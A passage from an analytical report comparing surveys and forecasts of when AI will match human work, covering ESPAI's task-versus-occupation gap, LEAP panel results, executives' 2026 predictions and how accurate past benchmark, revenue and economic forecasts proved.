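In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Answers about full automation of labour (FAOL) in the last decades of this century cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave answers close to an average of 40 or 50 per cent.

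Surveying more researchers gives a more precise estimate of their average opinion, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement among them. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents, so its published charts show a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could easily mistake for agreement among experts.

AI Impacts found few traits that predicted a researcher's forecast. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on forecasts for HLMI, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. Researchers may underestimate how divided they are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44 per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot".

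### The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations

Judging by their definitions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at about the same time. Both require unaided machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions also include instructions to disregard work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

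Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) long before they could do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour, or FAOL). The year by which they gave FAOL a 50 per cent chance was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The gap seems odd, because machines that could do each of a nurse's tasks could presumably do the nurse's job. There is some room for doubt, since combining tasks takes skill, but a combination such as noticing a patient's colour while handing over a pill is also a task. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more sceptical people choosing to answer about occupations.

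Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but suggest several candidates. One is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. This could explain part of the gap, but rough arithmetic suggests it can't explain most of it. The average forecast chance of arrival by 2051 is above 50 per cent for HLMI but only 20 per cent for FAOL. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a disaster that derails AI before 2051 at about 60 per cent or more.

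The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a very hard case, they were likely to give a later date for "all occupations". The HLMI question didn't include this exercise, so respondents may not have thought about what "every task" includes. Other 2023 results also suggest this. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem in 27 years, but of doing every task, which would include that one, in 24 years. The date for every task should be no earlier than the date for the hardest task on the list, although different people answered the two questions and a three-year difference could be noise.

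The respondents' answers count against another possible explanation, that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" makes them think of work at a computer. When they named jobs likely to be among the last automated, they mentioned computer and mathematical work most often (91 times), followed by science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). AI researchers seem to have picked jobs like their own more often than manual jobs such as roofing. They also gave robots an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, long before 2116.

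Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption. They could easily imagine a machine doing a task, but when asked about a fully automated occupation, they may have pictured a world in which nobody holds that job, which could come decades later. This would explain a long gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, and the published answers don't rule it out.

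No single year from the survey can represent what AI researchers expect, because a change of wording that should make almost no difference moves the answer by more than half a century. FAOL is arguably closer to the claim that AI will outperform people at all paid work, since employers pay for occupations, but HLMI gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. AI Impacts has contributed to this habit by leading its post *2022 AI expert survey results* with the HLMI forecast, though it acknowledged there that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the figure.

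Forecasts for both milestones moved sharply earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. This trend is more trustworthy than any of the dates because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, so if the wording added decades to every FAOL forecast, it would have done so in both years.

### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 per cent of those it reached took part. If people who expect rapid progress were more likely to reply, the forecast dates would be too early. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace describes several precautions. In the invitation, AI Impacts said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". It also offered everyone $50 to take part, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end.

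AI Impacts also compared the researchers who replied with those who didn't. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the averages much. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply. They tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

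Most of the other checks concern the survey's questions about human extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent for the whole sample, 5 per cent for respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 9 per cent for those who had thought about them a lot. The match between the first two figures is good evidence that worried activists did not create the 5 per cent result. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, since a person can be excited about fast progress without being worried about it.

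Even if the respondents were a representative sample, they might not be good forecasters. Grace and colleagues point out that their expertise is in AI research rather than forecasting, and that the large effects of small changes in wording are a reason to doubt the answers.

### Two surveys that asked other questions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

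This result is compatible with the ESPAI dates, although sceptics often present the two as conflicting, because AAAI asked about a method and AI Impacts asked about a date. A researcher could consistently doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough and still give HLMI an even chance by 2047, since researchers would have two decades to invent something else. Answers to the AAAI question also depend on what counts as a current approach. A respondent who took it to mean training bigger language models on more text might say "unlikely", but change the answer if it also covered agents that use tools and keep notes. Respondents may also have had different ideas of AGI in mind.

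A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, more than any round of ESPAI. The team concluded that researchers' views are more "normal" than public portrayals suggest, and urged policymakers to focus on harms that already worry the public. The larger sample is not necessarily more representative. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for its own 2023 survey, and adds that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has an interest in favouring its own survey, but a low response rate does increase the risk that the people who replied differ from those who did not.

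### Opinion in late 2026

All of these surveys predate the models of autumn 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. The questions and samples differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain. Support for a slowdown is also weak evidence of when researchers expect powerful systems to arrive, although people have more reason to want a slowdown if they think such systems are close.

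Many employees of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, expect very fast progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed the company's staff and adults in the United States. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Anthropic's staff may be better informed because they see new models early. But they also chose to work at a company that expects powerful AI soon, and they do much of their work on computers, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general or to what AI will be able to do in other people's jobs.

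The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a less formal account in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), writing that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers confidently say AI won't be able to do soon. At a 2017 meeting he attended, academic researchers were wary of speculating about what AI would be able to do, because earlier generations had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. He finds them still somewhat cautious in November 2026, but reports that some say when asked that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then carry on with their lives as before.

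This is one researcher's impression, and Conitzer presents it alongside an account of an October event run by an AI safety organisation, where people who expect rapid progress were probably overrepresented. The prediction Conitzer reports also covers only cognitive tasks, so a researcher could accept it and still expect people to do physical work, such as wiring houses, for many years.

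## How forecasts differ between groups

ESPAI covers only AI researchers, and AI Impacts has run it only four times in a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs a broader survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in summer 2025 and asks its panel new questions about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who took part that August and September: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

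### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
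- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The first criterion is demanding because AI would fail it by falling short in just one office occupation. The second is lenient, since few employers would pay five times a person's wages for slightly better work. The definition also leaves out physical tasks, so a system that couldn't give a patient a pill could still meet it.

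A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no cost limit. Panellists probably answered the longer version, because it is precise enough to score.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median year was 2047.

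All those years are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives a rough forecast without that condition.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The experts' estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2050 is conditional and shouldn't be quoted without its condition.

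Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate answer, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 90, 80 and 30 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does come, at 20, 90 and 50 per cent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 18, 72 and 15 per cent, and the median of those is 18 per cent. Multiplying the medians would be accurate if the people most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, which is plausible but not certain.

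Forecasters also have to predict when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on a narrower question too. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates their time horizon, the length of software task they can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

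### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at that date as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. The institute's report first presented this as a 23 per cent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

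A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A person might be almost certain that a party will win an election with 55 per cent of the vote, and it would be wrong to report this as a 55 per cent chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the two can differ. In an example adapted from that post, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The panellist should then expect an average share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, and a rule that penalises errors in proportion to their size would favour answering 20 per cent.

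Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks that 23 per cent of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also argued that the problem had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results. The correction describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell which question each panellist had in mind. The 23 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of how likely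 experts think rapid progress is.

Another critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that panellists had no slower option. The institute's researchers replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even so, calling a scenario "slow" may lead people to treat it as the least progress possible.

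This is less of a problem for the AGI question in the eighth wave. That question also depends on what panellists will think later, but it asks directly for a probability.

### Economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios to compare forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. This time, respondents gave a probability for each scenario. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61.4 per cent.

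Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, robots can wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts in these scenarios only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not anyone uses it.

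The economists expected AI to advance a great deal but the economy to change much less. The median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical medium-run forecasts by governments and private forecasters. Even if AI progress is rapid, economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050. They expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62 per cent now.

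Forecasts differed much less between the five groups than within them, so knowing that someone works for an AI company rather than a university would reveal little about that person's forecast. According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than about how fast AI would improve.

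### AI safety leaders

People who work on catastrophic risks from AI expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed people due to attend. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

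Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033. About half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

Their definition is harder to meet than LEAP's because it counts manual jobs and requires AI to be cheaper than people, but easier because it allows AI to fail completely at almost a tenth of roles and doesn't mention the best professionals. Several respondents said that including physical work made their dates later, and one said the date would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs. The difference in definitions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2033 and LEAP's 2050.

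Selection is a more likely cause. One critic complained that the organisers chose guests partly for their shared ideas, then presented the guests' agreement as a finding about the whole field. The organisers accepted that they had selected people concerned about existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the effect. Even a representative sample of AI safety leaders would probably give early dates, because people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make a career of preparing for it.

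### Anthropic's staff and the American public

On average, Anthropic's staff expect that by 2030 AI will be able to do the work that takes up 75 per cent of their working hours, while employed US adults expect 28 per cent, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the original study.

Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and a polling company questioned 10,980 US adults that month. Some questions let the public answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. On those questions, 12 to 21 per cent of the public chose "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out.

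Part of the gap is also due to differences between people's jobs. A cook and a programmer could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers about their own work. But those differences can't explain the gap on a question that was the same for everyone. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, 44 per cent of adults expected this.

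The staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do now, but disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves. Sacher and colleagues report that, among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff said a task took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers about AI into an economic model, which gave median economic growth in 2030 of 17.1 per cent for the staff and 5.4 per cent for the public. Neither group forecast these rates themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.5 per cent. The public's two figures may differ because many people have not thought through what their expectations about AI would mean for the economy, or because the model overestimates how much growth capable AI would produce.

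The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on why forecasts differ. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This link was about equally strong among the staff and the public, which suggests that the two groups differ mainly about the technology. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ mainly about its economic effects. Both findings can be right because the studies compared different people. When experts have fairly similar views of the technology, more of their remaining disagreement will be about economics.

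### Public forecasting platforms

Members of the public can submit and update predictions on forecasting platforms, which publish the combined result. Someone must be able to decide whether a predicted event has happened, so the questions tend to use concrete tests instead of phrases such as "all economically valuable work".

One long-running question on Metaculus, a popular forecasting platform, asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must hold a two-hour conversation that expert judges can't tell from a person's, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system could pass these tests and still be unable to run a two-year project. Conversely, software that could replace every accountant and lawyer would fail without a robot to build the car. The date forecast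 on this question therefore can't be compared directly with LEAP's or with either of ESPAI's.

Another Metaculus question is about when someone will develop a reliable and general household robot, with detailed conditions for what the robot must do. A commenter on titotal's article put the median forecast at mid-2032 as of December 2025. The forecast covers only domestic chores, so a robot that met the conditions might still be of little use for other physical work, such as roofing.

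### What company leaders and critics said in 2026

Several company leaders have given earlier dates than any of these groups. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, estimated that AI would replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI gave forecasts at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Dario Amodei gave one in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The table lists these forecasts with other statements from the year.

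| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Statement | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January | Powerful AI could be one or two years away, but might take much longer | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January | About an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have |
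| Elon Musk, xAI | January | AI may be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and will be by the end of 2027 | "Smarter than any human", with no test |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and company founder | January | Large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | Human-level intelligence, with no test |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | By March | AI will replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months | None; the forecast is about deployment |
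| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August | OpenAI will have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year | None given |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September | It is not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era has begun | None; called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September | AGI has arrived | None given |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | September | Huang offered no evidence that AGI has arrived | Ten difficult tasks, from a bet with Miles Brundage |

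Altman's prediction has a deadline of the end of December 2026, but it may be hard to check because it concerns a system that outsiders might not see and uses a term he did not define. Suleyman's forecast is clearer and far more demanding. Even if AI could do most professional work by late 2027, the forecast would fail if employers were slow to use it.

People who expect AI to become very capable can still disagree about its effect on jobs. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil sorts public figures by how they expect AI to affect the workforce. Amodei is among the "alarmed", who expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work in roughly a decade. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan are among the "excited", who expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor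 are among the "patient", who expect the change to take several decades or longer.

### What might explain the differences

Better information could explain why some groups expect faster progress. LEAP has twice asked the same people to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The table shows their average ratings.

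| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| The public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters' predictions moved closer to the experts' over those nine months, while the public's fell further behind both. This would make sense if superforecasters and experts follow AI more closely than the public does, and the news was better than they had expected. Most superforecasters don't build AI, yet their dates for AGI are slightly earlier than the experts', so people don't need inside knowledge to expect fast progress.

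Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today, so the staff's early dates must come from how they expect it to improve. The staff have watched several generations of models get better from inside the company, which may make them better judges of the trend or may lead them to assume that it will continue.

Anthropic's customers are the clearest example of self-selection. Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half of their work, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. That is a far larger share than the 28 per cent that employed US adults on average expect by 2030. People whose work suits AI are more likely to become users, and they may also learn to get more out of it. Anthropic called users' expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across professions and countries, but this agreement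 is weak evidence that they are right, because everyone in the sample had chosen to use the same product.

Self-selection matters less when one organisation recruits several professions in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Working in the AI industry therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people forecast very early dates. Choosing to work at a company founded on the belief that powerful AI is close may have a stronger effect.

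Many of the people in the table of statements have money at stake. A chief executive who says AGI is a year away may find it easier to raise funds, and Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. Critics can have a financial interest too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to large language models, so it would benefit if investors thought those models were a dead end. Safety organisations are more likely to attract donations if people think AGI is near.

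A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. It also can't explain why Hassabis's date is several years later than Amodei's, because both run leading AI developers and would gain from seeming close to success. Part of the difference may be that Hassabis requires AI to have every human cognitive ability. Amodei sets a higher standard in one respect, comparing AI with Nobel laureates, but AI has to meet it only in most relevant fields. A system that was brilliant at biology and programming but poor at learning from experience might meet Amodei's standard but not Hassabis's.

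## How accurate past forecasts have been

A forecaster's track record is more useful to know than whether they have money at stake, and many forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Most forecasters expected AI to improve on tests more slowly than it did, and many expected AI companies to earn less than they have. But most were right that AI would have little effect on national output and employment by now.

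### Test scores

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. It reports that both groups had thought the AI results that actually occurred were unlikely.

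| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

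The experts and the other group were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and far more carbon to be captured.

Experts don't always predict AI progress better than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest on AI progress in 2023 in which forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and experts underestimated them by more.

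The LEAP panel made the same kind of error. Todd, who joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most panellists, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, again above the panel's average, but AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

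Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. Going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A score that doubles at each step runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, but a forecaster who sees the first step and keeps adding two points will predict 10 instead of 32.

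Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found much better forecasts among 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert's baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
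| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters had to look only a year ahead. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that 24 per cent was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The final median was accurate partly because other people answered after the announcement.

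### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest known miss is the 2024 ESPAI's median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an open math problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. An internal OpenAI model solved one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November.

A median of 2054 probably leaves only a small chance of a much earlier solution. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2054 would imply only about a 4 per cent chance by September 2026. Todd, who had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, gave a similar figure of 7 per cent by December 2027. LEAP's experts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve,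 or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### The *AI 2027* scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median forecasts were later. They included many numbers so that people could check the scenario against events as they happened.

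*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so a change that took ten months in the scenario took about fifteen in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

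These percentages depend a good deal on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 65 per cent, whereas averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent. The August grading also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent and the best model scored 74.5 per cent. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in what the authors counted. They graded their own predictions, but they recorded failures, such as expecting the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and expecting much more public concern about AI.

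By November the same group thought it had been too cautious about how soon AI would speed up AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is now speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. The estimate of the speed-up is much less certain than a benchmark score, because it relies on METR's judgement that Anthropic's overall progress has sped up by between 1.3 and 3 times and its guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

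Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander judges it almost entirely right in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The forecast predicted some advances too late. For example, it expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. Alexander is a friendly source, because he also worked on *AI 2027*.

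### Use and revenue

Even forecasters who got the benchmarks right underestimated revenue. The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

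Several revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Some forecasts were too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be one of them, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

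AI use at work also grew somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 per cent.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but AI can be useful without outperforming people. A firm may buy a coding agent for its programmers without replacing any of them. *The Wire* also cites an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all of it. Revenue from those agents would be the same whether or not the extra code was released.

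### Output and employment

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. But national output and employment usually change slowly, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

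It also can't show who is right about the longer run, because people who disagree about AGI agreed on this. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Someone who expects people to keep most jobs for the rest of the century would have predicted the same for 2026.

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much economic change but too little technical progress. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

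### Failed predictions by well-known people

Public predictions have a very different record from the surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, it marked four as missed.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and the country still has too few. Hinton's advice was plainly bad, but a headcount measures deployment and can't show whether his prediction about feasibility was wrong. Testing that prediction would require comparing how well machines and radiologists read scans.

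Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. No such system existed by then, and Musk moved his prediction to a later date. Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, a prediction the AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. That verdict is more debatable because, although general-purpose agents found few users that year, coding agents became a large business.

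Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025 came true late. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's own code contributions in September. Other employers may take much longer to reach that share. Todd writes that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic, and that a listener who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That description fits Amodei's prediction about code better than Musk's prediction, which didn't specify how to test it.

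The site chose these predictions for being attention-grabbing, so their success rate of one in five doesn't show how often AI forecasts in general come true. All five settled predictions also say that AI will do something by a certain date, so they can be scored wrong only for expecting too much, never for expecting too little. If someone had entered "AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2054", it would now count as a success despite being 28 years off. People remember Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction about all human work because they were bold and wrong, but they rarely quote the forecasters who expected too little progress on MATH.

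### From test scores to all paid work

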